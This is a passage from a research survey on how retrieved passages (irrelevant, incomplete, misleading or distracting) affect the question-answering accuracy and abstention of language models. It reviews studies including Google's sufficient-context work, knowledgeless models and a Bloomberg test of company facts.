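|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, T-REx | 32.3% | 31.8% | −0.5 points | 1.5% |
| nanochat, Natural Questions | 22.6% | 19.4% | −3.2 points | 14% |
| nanochat, SQuAD | 16.9% | 15.4% | −1.5 points | 9% |
| Yandex, before the extra training | 60% (assumed) | 36–42% | −18 to −24 points | 30–40% |
| Yandex, after the extra training | 60% (assumed) | 54% | −6 points | 10% |

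These results can't be used to rank the models, because the questions, passages and prompts all differ. Yandex's with-context prompt also probably made its model's loss larger. In all four of the prompt's examples, the supporting documents contain the answer, which encourages the model to look for the answer there, but the documents for the test question don't contain it.

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) measured how much such examples matter by testing Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model scored 29.6% without passages. It scored 28.2% when a random passage was added to the test question but the examples had no passages. When each example also came with a top-ranked search result, a random passage with the test question lowered the score to 17.2%.

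The loss was 1.4 points (5% in relative terms) with one set of examples and 12.4 points (42%) with the other. The second relative loss is close to Yandex's. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, because the prompt with passages in its examples also included a statement that the evidence could help the model. The larger Llama-2-70B had the same weakness, falling from 38.4% without passages to 28.8% with random ones when its examples included top-ranked results.

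Yandex's report shows how an example in the prompt can steer a model. After training on synthetic questions and answers, a model correctly gave the poet Lermontov's age at death as 26. When the prompt first gave Pushkin's year of birth as an example, the model answered the same question with 1814, the year Lermontov was born.

The 30–40% loss is best understood as an effect of both the irrelevant documents and the examples that encourage reliance on documents. The improvement to 10% is easier to interpret because it comes from the same diagnostic test before and after a change in training.

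### Training with irrelevant passages

Training a model to ignore useless documents might also make it ignore useful ones. The finished Yandex model tied for the best score (74.1%) among six models on a test of financial questions with 128,000 tokens of context, so it can evidently still use long documents. But it might have scored higher without the extra examples. Two earlier studies tested the effects of such training more directly.

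Li and colleagues call their method knowledge-aware fine-tuning. It gives the model a different target for each type of passage:

| Passage in the training example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| Contains the true answer | The true answer |
| Altered to support a plausible false answer | The false answer |
| Irrelevant | The answer it gave without a passage before this training |
| None | The answer it gave without a passage before this training |

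The model also learns to add a note on whether its answer came from the context. One question asks how British art survived in Normandy, but the passage describes how Norman art survived in Britain. The original T5 model copied "stonework and metalwork" from the passage. The trained model answered that the art survived in museums and labelled the passage irrelevant.

The third row of the table is unusual because ordinary question-answering datasets require the true answer even when the passage doesn't contain it. A model can then answer correctly only from its weights, so it learns to ignore passages in general. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the share of TriviaQA training passages that were labelled as relevant but did not support the answer. Reducing that share from about 63% to about 5% raised the rate at which the larger T5 model followed an altered passage from 37% to 54%,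 even without any altered passages in training.

With the full method, Google's PaLM 540B was six times as robust to irrelevant passages as a version with ordinary fine-tuning, and 1.6 times as robust as the original model. The robustness score measures how often the model avoids copying its answer from the passage. A wrong answer from memory counts as a success, so the score doesn't show how much accuracy the method preserved.

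The method also takes a lot of computation and data preparation. Since the targets include the model's own earlier answers, every new model needs its own dataset, and training PaLM 540B took 12,190 hours of TPU time. The method has only been tried on question answering. A more serious drawback, for users who want the truth, is that the model learns to follow false passages. Given an altered text, it answers that Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters played in The Rolling Stones. It also learns to repeat its mistakes when the passage is irrelevant, where "I don't know" might be better.

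Yoran and colleagues showed that a much smaller dataset can work. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions with their correct answers. Each question came with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, chosen with equal probability. Training took at most three and a half hours on one GPU. They compared this model with one trained without passages and one trained only with top results.

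| Training passages | Score with a top result | Score with a random passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| Top results only | 46.3% | 31.4% |
| A mix of top, low-ranked and random | 45.7% | 33.8% |

The model with mixed training scored 2.4 points higher with random passages than the model trained on top results only. It scored 0.6 points lower with top results, a difference within the variation between training runs. Its 33.8% with random passages was almost as good as the 34.1% scored by the model trained and tested without passages. This suggests that very little of the distraction remained, although the difference isn't strictly a no-context gap because the two scores come from different models.

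The benefit was less certain on unfamiliar types of question. Yoran and colleagues trained another version on two sets of multi-step questions and tested it on two different sets. On one, which asks for rough numerical estimates, it scored 27.6% with random passages, against 29.3% for a model trained and tested without them. On the other, fine-tuning without passages lowered closed-book accuracy from 47.4% to 40.8%. Both test sets are small (286 and 120 questions), so the exact figures are uncertain. Operators should test such a model on their own questions before relying on it.

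Operators who can't retrain a model can filter its answers instead. Yoran and colleagues had the model answer each question with and without the passage. A small second model checked whether the passage supported the answer given with it, and if it didn't, the system used the closed-book answer. This removed nearly all the harm from random passages on Natural Questions, but it also discarded useful passages. On one set of multi-step questions, top search results raised the score from 32.0 to 56.0 without the filter and only to 39.9 with it. The system also has to generate every answer twice.

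(Later sections cover fine-tuning on hard distractors and rewards for using relevant evidence.)

### Instruction tuning and reliance on context

Yandex's training made its model depend too much on documents. Ordinary instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow users' requests, can eventually have the opposite effect. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked three open models of about 7 billion parameters through this stage. At intervals, they gave each model passages or instructions that conflicted with what it had learned, and counted how often it followed them.

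Reliance on context first rose and then fell. For Llama2-7B, it went from 30% to 60% and then dropped to around 35%. Scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading kept improving, so those tests alone would not have revealed the decline.

Their explanation depends on two kinds of training example. Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question asks what instrument Emmy played. The model has never heard of Emmy, so it needs the passage. If the passage and question are about Einstein instead, it can answer from the passage or from its weights. Early in training, the model makes larger errors on examples like Emmy's, so these cause most of the changes to its weights and teach it to use the passage. Once it handles them well, examples like Einstein's have more influence. The model can reduce its remaining errors on those by using facts stored in its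 weights, and it comes to rely less on the passage.

Goyal and colleagues derived this pattern mathematically for a simplified one-layer model. They also tested simpler explanations on real language models. The decline remained after they removed training examples that had no context, and also when they prompted the model to favour the context. It often began well before the model had seen all the training data once, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

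This may also explain why Yandex saw the reverse. If every training question needs its documents and the documents always contain the answer, training never rewards the model for answering from knowledge stored in its weights. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested the other's data.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They tuned the same base models on the same instructions, once with supporting passages and once without. The versions tuned with passages scored 5.5 points higher on average when given relevant passages at test time, but did worse when given none. For a single model, a roughly even mix of examples with and without passages gave the best balance.

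Keeping both versions and choosing between them based on whether the question came with a passage worked even better, but it requires storing and running a second model. It also wouldn't solve Yandex's problem, because a question with an irrelevant document would go to the version that relies more on documents.

Other attempts to restore context reliance have also had drawbacks. Goyal and colleagues found that adding altered passages to the training data helped mainly on tasks that resembled the added examples. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on context made the model more faithful to its passages but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Shorter responses were part of the reason, but the score also dropped considerably on examples where response length had barely changed.

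A gentler approach is to mark the training examples that need their context, which requires a reliable way to identify them. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that such examples were rare in three instruction-tuning datasets and marking them improved results on tasks that depend on context.

### Models trained to recall less

A more drastic way to make a model rely on its passages is to stop it from learning facts. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and works in the pre-training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. The model could still learn grammar and general patterns, but it rarely saw who did what. At test time, the system replaces names in the question and passage in the same way, then restores the real names in the answer.

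For each such model, they also trained a standard one with the same design on the same text with its names intact. The knowledgeless models were much less accurate closed-book. With 1.7 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens of training text, the knowledgeless model scored 2.1% on LAMA against the standard model's 27.3%, and 1.1% on SQuAD against 24.7%. With retrieved Wikipedia passages, however, the knowledgeless model did better than the standard one, scoring 44.9 against 35.7 on Natural Questions and 63.4 against 52.8 on TriviaQA. It also abstained more often, on 19% of Natural Questions instead of 11%.

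The no-context gap exaggerates the benefit because it depends on closed-book accuracy. On SQuAD with passages, the knowledgeless model scored 53.8%, only 6.1 points above the standard model's 47.7%, but its gap was 52.7 points, compared with 23.0 for the standard model.

To study the trade-off, Cohen and colleagues varied the share of recognised names they replaced. They trained these models on 2.5 billion tokens of text and averaged the scores over several tests.

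| Names replaced | Accuracy with context | Closed-book accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1% | 34.1% |
| 50% | 44.5% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 47.3% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 48.1% | 2.9% |

Replacing half the names seems a poor trade-off, since it lowers recall by 13.2 points for a gain of 1.4. Training the standard model further on text without names gave a better balance, with 46.8% with context and 28.5% without. Some of that gain may simply come from the additional training, though.

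The main drawback of such a model is that it is nearly useless for factual questions when the search fails. The system also needs a name-recognition step for every prompt, and skipping it lowered the score on a fact-checking test from 93.8 to 89.6. The experiments were small, with at most 3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, whereas Yandex used 17.5 trillion tokens for general pre-training alone. It is not known whether the advantage would hold at that scale.

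Models could still be distracted after their recall was suppressed. When Cohen and colleagues inserted irrelevant or misleading sentences into the evidence, the standard model's score fell from 91.2 to 78.5 and the knowledgeless model's from 92.0 to 82.6. The knowledgeless model had few stored facts for the extra sentences to override, so at least some of its 9.4-point loss must have come from choosing the wrong part of the supplied text, which removing stored knowledge can't fix.

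## Incomplete passages: Google's study of sufficient context

When a passage is on the right subject but lacks the fact the user needs, a model should supply that fact from memory or abstain. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often models do either. Most of the team worked at Google, and they presented the study in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They wanted to know whether RAG systems give wrong answers because models misuse passages that contain enough information or because the passages lack it.

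### What counts as sufficient

In the blog post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, team members Rashtchian and Juan (2025) explain sufficient context with a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error. Its code, 404, supposedly comes from a room 404 that held a database of error messages, and the user wants to know which famous laboratory the room was in. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient, while one explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page is insufficient, although it is about the same error.

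Formally, a context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" here means the right kind of answer, such as a location for a question about a birthplace, whether or not it is true. The CERN passage would be just as sufficient if the story about room 404 were a legend, and the false statement "Steven Spielberg directed *The Dark Knight*" is sufficient for the question about the film's director. So a misleading passage can count as sufficient, and an operator who has checked for sufficiency still has to check that the source is right.

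Because the definition ignores truth, a system can check whether a passage is sufficient before it replies, without anyone knowing the answer in advance. Older methods usually tested whether a passage supported a particular reference answer, which is impossible when a real user asks something new.

Joren and colleagues also set rules for borderline cases. A reader may combine up to four linked facts but may not invent a link. For example, a passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. That judgement relies on some outside knowledge, that no train runs from Texas to France, so two careful raters could disagree about the same passage.

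### The automatic rater and the three datasets

The team labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages by hand, choosing hard cases in which an insufficient passage often mentioned names from the question. They then gave the same pairs to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, with instructions and one worked example. Gemini's labels matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking only whether the passage contained the reference answer matched them on 80.9%.

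*Sufficient Context* (Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk on the study, shows with an example why text matching falls short. The question is how many winners of the Nobel Peace Prize have been assassinated, and the context is about 500,000 characters of text on the laureates. The rater marked the context as sufficient because a reader could find the three victims (Martin Luther King Jr., Anwar Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin) and count them.

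The rater's 93% accuracy comes from a test on 115 pairs, in which it made about eight errors. Its true accuracy on similar pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to 96%.

Joren and colleagues used the rater to sort three datasets, after cutting each context to 6,000 tokens (word fragments):

| Dataset | Questions | Source of the passages | Rated sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 452, with an emphasis on facts that change | Web pages that people chose to support the answers | 77.4% |
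| Musique | 500 that combine two to four simpler questions | 20 snippets that come with each question | 44.6% |
| HotpotQA | 500 with one or more steps | The top five results from a search of Wikipedia | About 44% |

The figure for Musique is surprisingly low, given that the researchers used the part of the dataset that its creators call answerable. Raising the limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens made almost no difference.

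Gemini then compared each model's response with the reference answers and labelled it correct, wrong or an abstention. Joren and colleagues call every wrong answer a hallucination, though the word usually refers only to invented answers. Some failures with sufficient passages occurred because the passage and the reference answer disagreed, so a model that repeated the passage's answer would have counted as hallucinating.

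### Accuracy with and without enough information

The table shows how often four models were right when they had passages.

| Model | FreshQA, sufficient | FreshQA, insufficient | Musique, sufficient | Musique, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% | 41.2% | 83.4% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% | 44.1% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 59.5% |
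| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 33.3% | 74.0% | 40.4% | 66.7% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% | 6.9% | 23.3% | 10.1% | 64.1% | 37.9% |

Every model did better with sufficient passages, but even the best models missed about 11% of the FreshQA questions that came with enough information. Better search alone would therefore not make every answer correct.

The columns cover different questions, so the difference between them isn't purely an effect of missing information. If few web pages state a fact clearly, a search is more likely to miss it and a model is less likely to have learned it. To isolate the effect of missing information, researchers would have to keep the question fixed and delete the decisive sentence from its passage.

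Long text may have hurt Gemma, Google's open model, as much as incomplete text did. With sufficient passages, it answered barely a quarter of the FreshQA questions correctly, but 64.1% of those in HotpotQA. Joren and colleagues attribute the difference to HotpotQA's shorter contexts.

### Do passages make models less willing to abstain?

Joren and colleagues report that models abstained less once they had passages. The share of abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Rashtchian and Juan add that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The researchers suggest that the presence of any context makes a model more confident. (A later section describes a score that uses lost abstentions to measure how distracting a passage is.)

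Gemini's 100% abstention rate without search results comes from FreshQA, and Joren and colleagues think the changing facts in that dataset may explain it. But it is hard to believe that Gemini had stored none of the 452 answers. The prompts that Joren and colleagues print for the large models include an instruction to use "only the provided search results". If they kept that instruction when there were no results, Gemini was following it by abstaining every time, and the 100% doesn't show what it knew. Fasolino's test in the first section had a similar problem, although its strict instruction came with the passages.

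Claude's two abstention rates seem to come from different sets of questions. The 84.1% must come from FreshQA, since it is a possible share of 452 questions but not of 500. But with passages, Claude answered about 64% of all FreshQA questions correctly, so it can't have abstained on 52% of them. The 52% would fit the 102 questions with insufficient passages (53 out of 102), which would mean the comparison is between the whole dataset and its hardest part. Gemini's 18.6% could also refer to either group.

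Gemma's two figures, 10.2% and 66.1%, need the same check. Rashtchian and Juan don't name the dataset, but the figures fit only Musique, where 10.2% is 51 of all 500 questions and 66.1% is 183 of the 277 with insufficient passages. The two figures therefore don't cover the same questions. Even if all 51 wrong answers without context were among those 277, the starting rate on that subset would be 51/277 = 18.4%. Gemma's rate of wrong answers therefore rose by at least 66.1 − 18.4 = 47.7 points on matching questions, compared with the 55.9 points between the published figures.

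A drop in abstention can be an improvement, because the model may now answer correctly where it used to abstain. Gemini got no FreshQA questions right without passages and about 78% right with them, so it correctly answered most of the questions it stopped abstaining on.

The comparison is fairer for two smaller open models, since each answered the same questions with and without passages. Both prompts allowed "I don't know", but one told the model to answer from its own knowledge and the other told it to answer from the document.

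| Model and dataset | Correct, without → with passages | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 2.8% → 19.6% | 76.4% → 53.6% | 20.8% → 26.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8% → 36.8% | 57.0% → 40.4% | 24.2% → 22.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 6.6% → 28.8% | 29.8% → 11.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 7.6% → 9.2% | 60.4% → 44.2% |

Adding passages reduced abstention in three of the four comparisons but increased wrong answers in only one. The no-context gaps were all positive, between 14.6 and 22.2 points. Rashtchian and Juan's heading "Adding context leads to more hallucinations" is too general, because whether passages produced more errors depended on the model and on how much information the passages contained.

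### Why models are right with insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues' summary says the large commercial models correctly answered 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages. Chance explains some of this, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, and a question about which of two bands has more members isn't much harder to guess. A model can also guess which meaning of an ambiguous question the questioner intended.

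Sometimes a passage contains only part of the answer, and the model fills in the rest from memory. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model has to recall the role itself. In other cases the passage contains all the pieces, but connecting them takes more steps than the definition of sufficient context allows.

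Joren and colleagues believe the main reason is that models had already stored many of the answers. But models were still right on many questions after the researchers removed those each model could answer without a passage. That would suggest the incomplete passages helped, perhaps by prompting recall, as the article extracts did in Calderon and colleagues' storage test. However, removing these questions rules out stored knowledge only if models give the answers they know when asked without a passage. Gemini abstained on every FreshQA question without passages, so none of those questions could be removed for it.

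Rater errors could also explain a fair share of the right answers on FreshQA. In the test on 115 pairs, the rater marked about 6.5% of the sufficient passages as insufficient. At that rate, roughly 24 of the 102 FreshQA passages it called insufficient would have held enough information. The rate may be lower in practice, because the 115 pairs were unusually hard. On Musique, where fewer passages were sufficient, the same calculation gives only about 14 of 277.

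The pairs with human labels avoid this problem. On the 52 that people judged insufficient, five models were right only 8–23% of the time, abstained on 50–73% and were wrong on 15–40%. This sample is small and deliberately difficult, but it shows that 35–62% is not a general rate of correct answers with incomplete passages. The rate depends on how well known the answers are and how easy they are to guess.

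The scoring also doesn't match the instructions. The prompt limited the models to the search results, but a correct answer from memory still counted as a success, so the scores don't show whether a model kept to its passages.

### Selective answering

An operator could have a system abstain whenever the rater finds the passages insufficient. On Musique, GPT-4o got 186 questions right with sufficient passages and 170 right with insufficient ones. The rule would discard all 170, almost half of GPT-4o's correct answers.

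Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question from the retrieved passages.
2. It estimates its confidence. GPT-4o and Gemini gave their two most likely answers with a probability for each. For open models, the researchers drew 20 responses and had the model judge five times whether an answer was correct.
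3. A separate rater, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. FLAMe is less accurate than Gemini (87.8% on the 115 pairs) but cheaper to run.
4. A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, turns the confidence and the label into an estimate of how likely the answer is to be wrong.
5. If the risk is above a chosen threshold, the system replaces the answer with an abstention.

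The label therefore influences whether the system gives an answer but does not determine it. The system can still give a high-confidence answer when the passage is insufficient, or withhold a low-confidence answer when the passage is sufficient.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. If the threshold then removes 300 answers, of which 120 were right, 700 answers remain and 580 of them are right. Selective accuracy rises from 70% to 82.9%, while coverage falls from 100% to 70%. Wrong answers drop from 300 to 120, but the system also loses 120 right ones.

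A confidence score alone can trade coverage for accuracy, but adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by up to 2–10% at the same coverage, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage, where the system kept only the safest answers. Gemini gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label added nothing for Gemma on Musique, and its regression weight was zero. Gemma got so few of those questions right that predicting an error was usually correct anyway.

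These gains are modest, but the method works with models that an operator can't retrain, and a hospital could set a stricter threshold than a trivia app. Fitting the formula requires a set of questions with known answers. FLAMe also processes long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any one chunk is. It can miss an answer that depends on combining facts from two chunks, which is a weakness for questions with several steps.

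Joren and colleagues also tried to teach the small open models to abstain. They fine-tuned them on 2,000 questions with passages, changing the answer to "I don't know" for 400 questions whose passages were insufficient. Wrong answers on Musique still increased, from 26.8% to 36.2% for Llama and from 59.4% to 74.8% for Mistral, and both models also got worse on HotpotQA. This is probably partly because the researchers kept the version of each model with the most correct answers, which favours guessing. The result doesn't show that training for abstention must fail.

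### Questions that need both memory and a passage

In many of these cases a model can succeed only by adding a stored fact to one from the passage. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested this skill directly. (This is a different Cheng from the one behind *The FACTS Leaderboard*.)

They first tested each model on individual facts and kept only those it got right. For each of these, they made up a second fact that the model couldn't have stored and wrote a question that needed both. For example, a model that has stored the shape of the Earth is given the sentence "Z-man was born on earth" and asked for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The questions were multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option.

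Even the neutral prompt instructed models to combine the given information with their own knowledge. A stronger prompt said the information was insufficient and instructed them to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often four of the six models chose "unknown" on the biology questions, which involved made-up organisms.

| Model | No passage | New fact, neutral prompt | New fact, stronger prompt | Both facts supplied |
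|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 65.8% | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9% | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 28.6% |

The clearest evidence comes from comparing the second and last columns of figures, which differ in whether the prompt also stated a fact that the model had already given correctly. Stating it cut GPT-4o's "unknown" responses from 59.9% to 8.1%. Apart from some lucky guesses in the first step, nearly all of that difference must come from a failure to recall or use the stored fact. A general inability to reason from two facts doesn't explain it, because the models did much better when the prompt contained both.

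The comparison with no passage is weaker evidence. Adding the new fact lowered most models' accuracy on the biology questions, and Cheng and colleagues present this as a sign that context suppresses memory. But without the passage, a model has no information about a made-up organism, so "unknown" is the sensible choice. Models that answered anyway were inferring an answer from the organism's name or guessing from the options. The passage may have discouraged those inferences as well as the use of stored facts.

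Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly without the new fact but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model had relied on the context and the answer options, sometimes responding that the information was insufficient. Because the sample contained only failures, this figure describes how the model fails and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

The stronger prompt helped every model in the table, but an operator must know that a passage is incomplete before using the prompt. A sufficiency rater could identify incomplete passages, although neither team tested one with the prompt.

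Asking the model to recall first may be more practical. In a related test, models received irrelevant text with questions about facts they had already gotten right. GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time under the neutral prompt, but 0.5% of the time when the prompt required it to write out its own knowledge before answering. This fits Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that systems should separate recall from reasoning. They suspect, but didn't test, that the problem begins in instruction tuning, where training examples usually call for either the context or stored knowledge and rarely both.

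All these models date from 2024, and the problem may have shrunk since. OpenAI's o1, the only one of the six built to reason at length before answering, was also the only one that chose "unknown" less often when given the new fact. When given irrelevant text, it chose "unknown" only 6.1% of the time.

### When a search misses the figures in an annual report

Newer models still depend heavily on the passage for facts they are unlikely to have stored. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, August 2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6. The 2,967 questions covered topics such as revenue, cash flow and business segments in 495 companies' annual reports. Some reports ran to over 700 pages, so a search picked the five 1,000-token chunks that best matched each question, and every model received the same chunks.

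Average accuracy was 77.9% when the chunks held the needed information and 12.0% on the 575 questions where the search had missed some or all of it. The two figures come from different questions, and those where the search failed may also have been harder to answer, for instance because key financial figures are often spread over several pages. So the 65.9-point difference doesn't measure exactly how much a failed search lowers accuracy. It isn't a no-context gap either, because the models still had five chunks of the report when the search failed and never answered without any.

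Some of the 12.0% came from the chunks, because Spörer counted a search as failed if the chunks didn't cover the full reference answer, and these incomplete chunks sometimes still included the main figure. Grok 4 had the lowest accuracy on these questions, at 6.6%, and the four models tested last had the highest, between 20% and 29%. A newer version of the Claude judge graded those four, which may explain part of their lead.

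Spörer uses the low average as evidence that the models had not memorised the test's answers during training. The low average does make widespread memorisation unlikely, but the task was to answer only from the report, so a model might have memorised a figure without giving it. Only a closed-book run could rule that out.

The contrast with the 35–62% in Joren and colleagues' study is still informative. When a passage is incomplete, a model has many ways to answer a general-knowledge question, such as remembering the answer or guessing correctly between two bands, but very few ways to give a company's operating cash flow in a particular year. An operator whose users ask about such figures should therefore not expect the model's stored knowledge to make up for a poor search.

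Failed searches accounted for 48.9% of errors in Spörer's test. Overall accuracy was about 65%. If the search had always succeeded and the missed questions were no harder than the rest, accuracy would have risen by about 13 points, to 77.9%. The remaining errors happened with the right text in the prompt. For example, only two of the twenty models gave the expected answer about Unilever's segments in 2021. The reference answer listed five areas for strategic growth, but the chunks also contained the company's three formal reporting segments, which many readers would consider the better answer. Under Joren and colleagues' rules, a passage is not sufficient if it supports two different answers without showing which one the question calls for.

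## Company facts with no, correct, misleading and distracting passages

The figures in Spörer's annual reports are so specific that a model is unlikely to remember them. Basic company facts, such as where a firm has its headquarters, are better for comparing memory with passages, because models have stored some of them and not others. In August 2026, researchers at Bloomberg, the financial-data company, published a test of six models on about 2,100 companies from 15 stock indices, including Ghana's and the S&P 500. Each model answered with no passage, with a correct one, with a false one and with an irrelevant one.

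The roughly 15,000 to 17,000 questions concern a company's founding year, industry, headquarters or key people. Some name the company and ask for the fact, and others give the fact and ask for the company. Every question has four options, none of which is "I don't know". A model that can't determine the answer therefore has to guess, which affects the results a good deal.

### One question in four conditions

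Suppose the question is which industry Apple belongs to, and the options are Information Technology, Health Care, Energy and Utilities. The right answer is the same in every condition.

| Condition | Text supplied with the question |
|---|---|
| No passage | Nothing |
| Correct | The opening paragraph of Wikipedia's article on Apple |
| Misleading | The opening paragraph on Johnson & Johnson, with "Apple" in place of the company's name, so that Apple is a drug maker in New Brunswick, New Jersey |
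| Distracting | The same paragraph with Johnson & Johnson's name left in |

To make a false passage, the researchers picked one of the wrong options, took the summary of the company it came from and inserted the target's name. In the example, the misleading and distracting passages differ only in that name. This is the best feature of the design, because any difference in the harm they do must come from which company the text claims to describe. (Elsewhere the appendix describes a subtler method, which changes only the fact in question within the target's own summary. The worked example doesn't follow it.)

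The distracting passage replaces the correct summary, so the condition tests whether a model still gives its stored answer when the prompt contains irrelevant text. It doesn't test whether the model can pick the right passage out of several, as the mixed prompts for nanochat did.

"Irrelevant" is also slightly inaccurate, since the paragraph on Johnson & Johnson supports one of the wrong options. That should make it a harder distractor than a paragraph picked at random. But on questions that ask which company fits a fact, the paragraph could even help, because it describes one of the wrong companies and may let the model rule it out.

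The prompts with passages include the instruction "Use the provided context if helpful", so the model is free to ignore the passage. This avoids the problem in Fasolino's test, where the instructions ruled out answers from memory.

### Accuracy by market without a passage

All six models did better on companies from large, English-speaking markets than on those from smaller or less-covered ones. The appendix sorts companies into groups by each model's accuracy without a passage. These groups seem to consist of whole markets, since a single company has too few questions to produce a baseline such as 28%. The table gives the approximate accuracy of each model's weakest and strongest groups.

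| Model | Founding year | Industry | Key people | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19–35% | 65–89% | 23–65% | 28–76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52–88% | 73–96% | 38–77% | 38–94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22–76% | 77–96% | 25–84% | 52–98% |
| GPT-5 nano | 54–95% | 78–99% | 38–79% | 64–98% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79–99% | 77–99% | 46–83% | 76–99% |
| GPT-5 | 93–100% | 80–99% | 58–98% | 80–99% |

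The researchers conclude that larger models are more accurate everywhere but keep the same relative disparities, though this depends on the measure. On headquarters questions, the absolute gap between the weakest and strongest groups is much smaller for GPT-5 (19 points) than for the smallest Llama (48 points). But GPT-5 still got about 20% of the questions wrong in its weakest group, compared with 1% in its strongest.

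It is less clear that geography causes these differences. The British companies come from the FTSE 250, which excludes the country's hundred largest listed firms, while the French ones come from the CAC 40, which consists of the largest, so the comparison mixes fame with country. The researchers ranked companies by revenue within each index to control for size, and differences between markets remained. But that ranking treats the largest firms in Ghana as equal to the largest in the S&P 500, so it can't remove differences in size between markets.

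A company's size probably matters quite a lot to how accurately models answer questions about it. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) tested models on companies' financial details and related their accuracy to market value. In its regressions, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for a regional effect. It uses the same 100 questions about official statistics for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Models wrote their own answers, so they had no options to guess from. In English, eight models averaged 49–50% on the British and American versions and 20% on the Nigerian one. The strongest three, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, scored 66–79% on the British and American versions, but no model scored above 31% on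 the Nigerian one in any language.

Asking in Yorùbá instead of English lowered scores on the Nigerian questions by another 9 points, and letting models reply in English recovered almost none of the loss. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the facts. They may be right, but Calderon and colleagues showed that a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored, and changing the language of the answer doesn't test for this. The results also rest on fewer independent facts than there are questions, because 81 of the Nigerian answers came from one survey report.

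The deficit depends on the kind of fact as well as the country. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the test to all 54 African countries, their best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics.

A model's country of origin might matter too. Wang, Cao and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, compared ChatGPT with the Chinese model DeepSeek on financial predictions about the same Chinese firms. ChatGPT was more optimistic and less accurate, which they attribute to the information available to it. The three American models in the Nigerian study showed no such home advantage, doing no better overall on American statistics than on British ones. Both findings may hold, because forecasting a firm's results is a different task from recalling a published figure.

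### GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini

In the Bloomberg paper's main results, GPT-5 unexpectedly scored lower than the smaller GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 was right on 78% of questions that name the company and 73% of those that ask which company fits, while GPT-5 mini was right on 89% of both. The researchers looked for an error in how they had read or scored the responses, found none and left the result unexplained.

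The appendix suggests that the overall figures are wrong, or at least come from a different set of responses. In the table above, GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-5 mini at both ends of the range on all four attributes. If GPT-5 had scored as low in every market as in its weakest group, it would still have averaged about 78% across the attributes, above the 75.5% average of its two reported scores.

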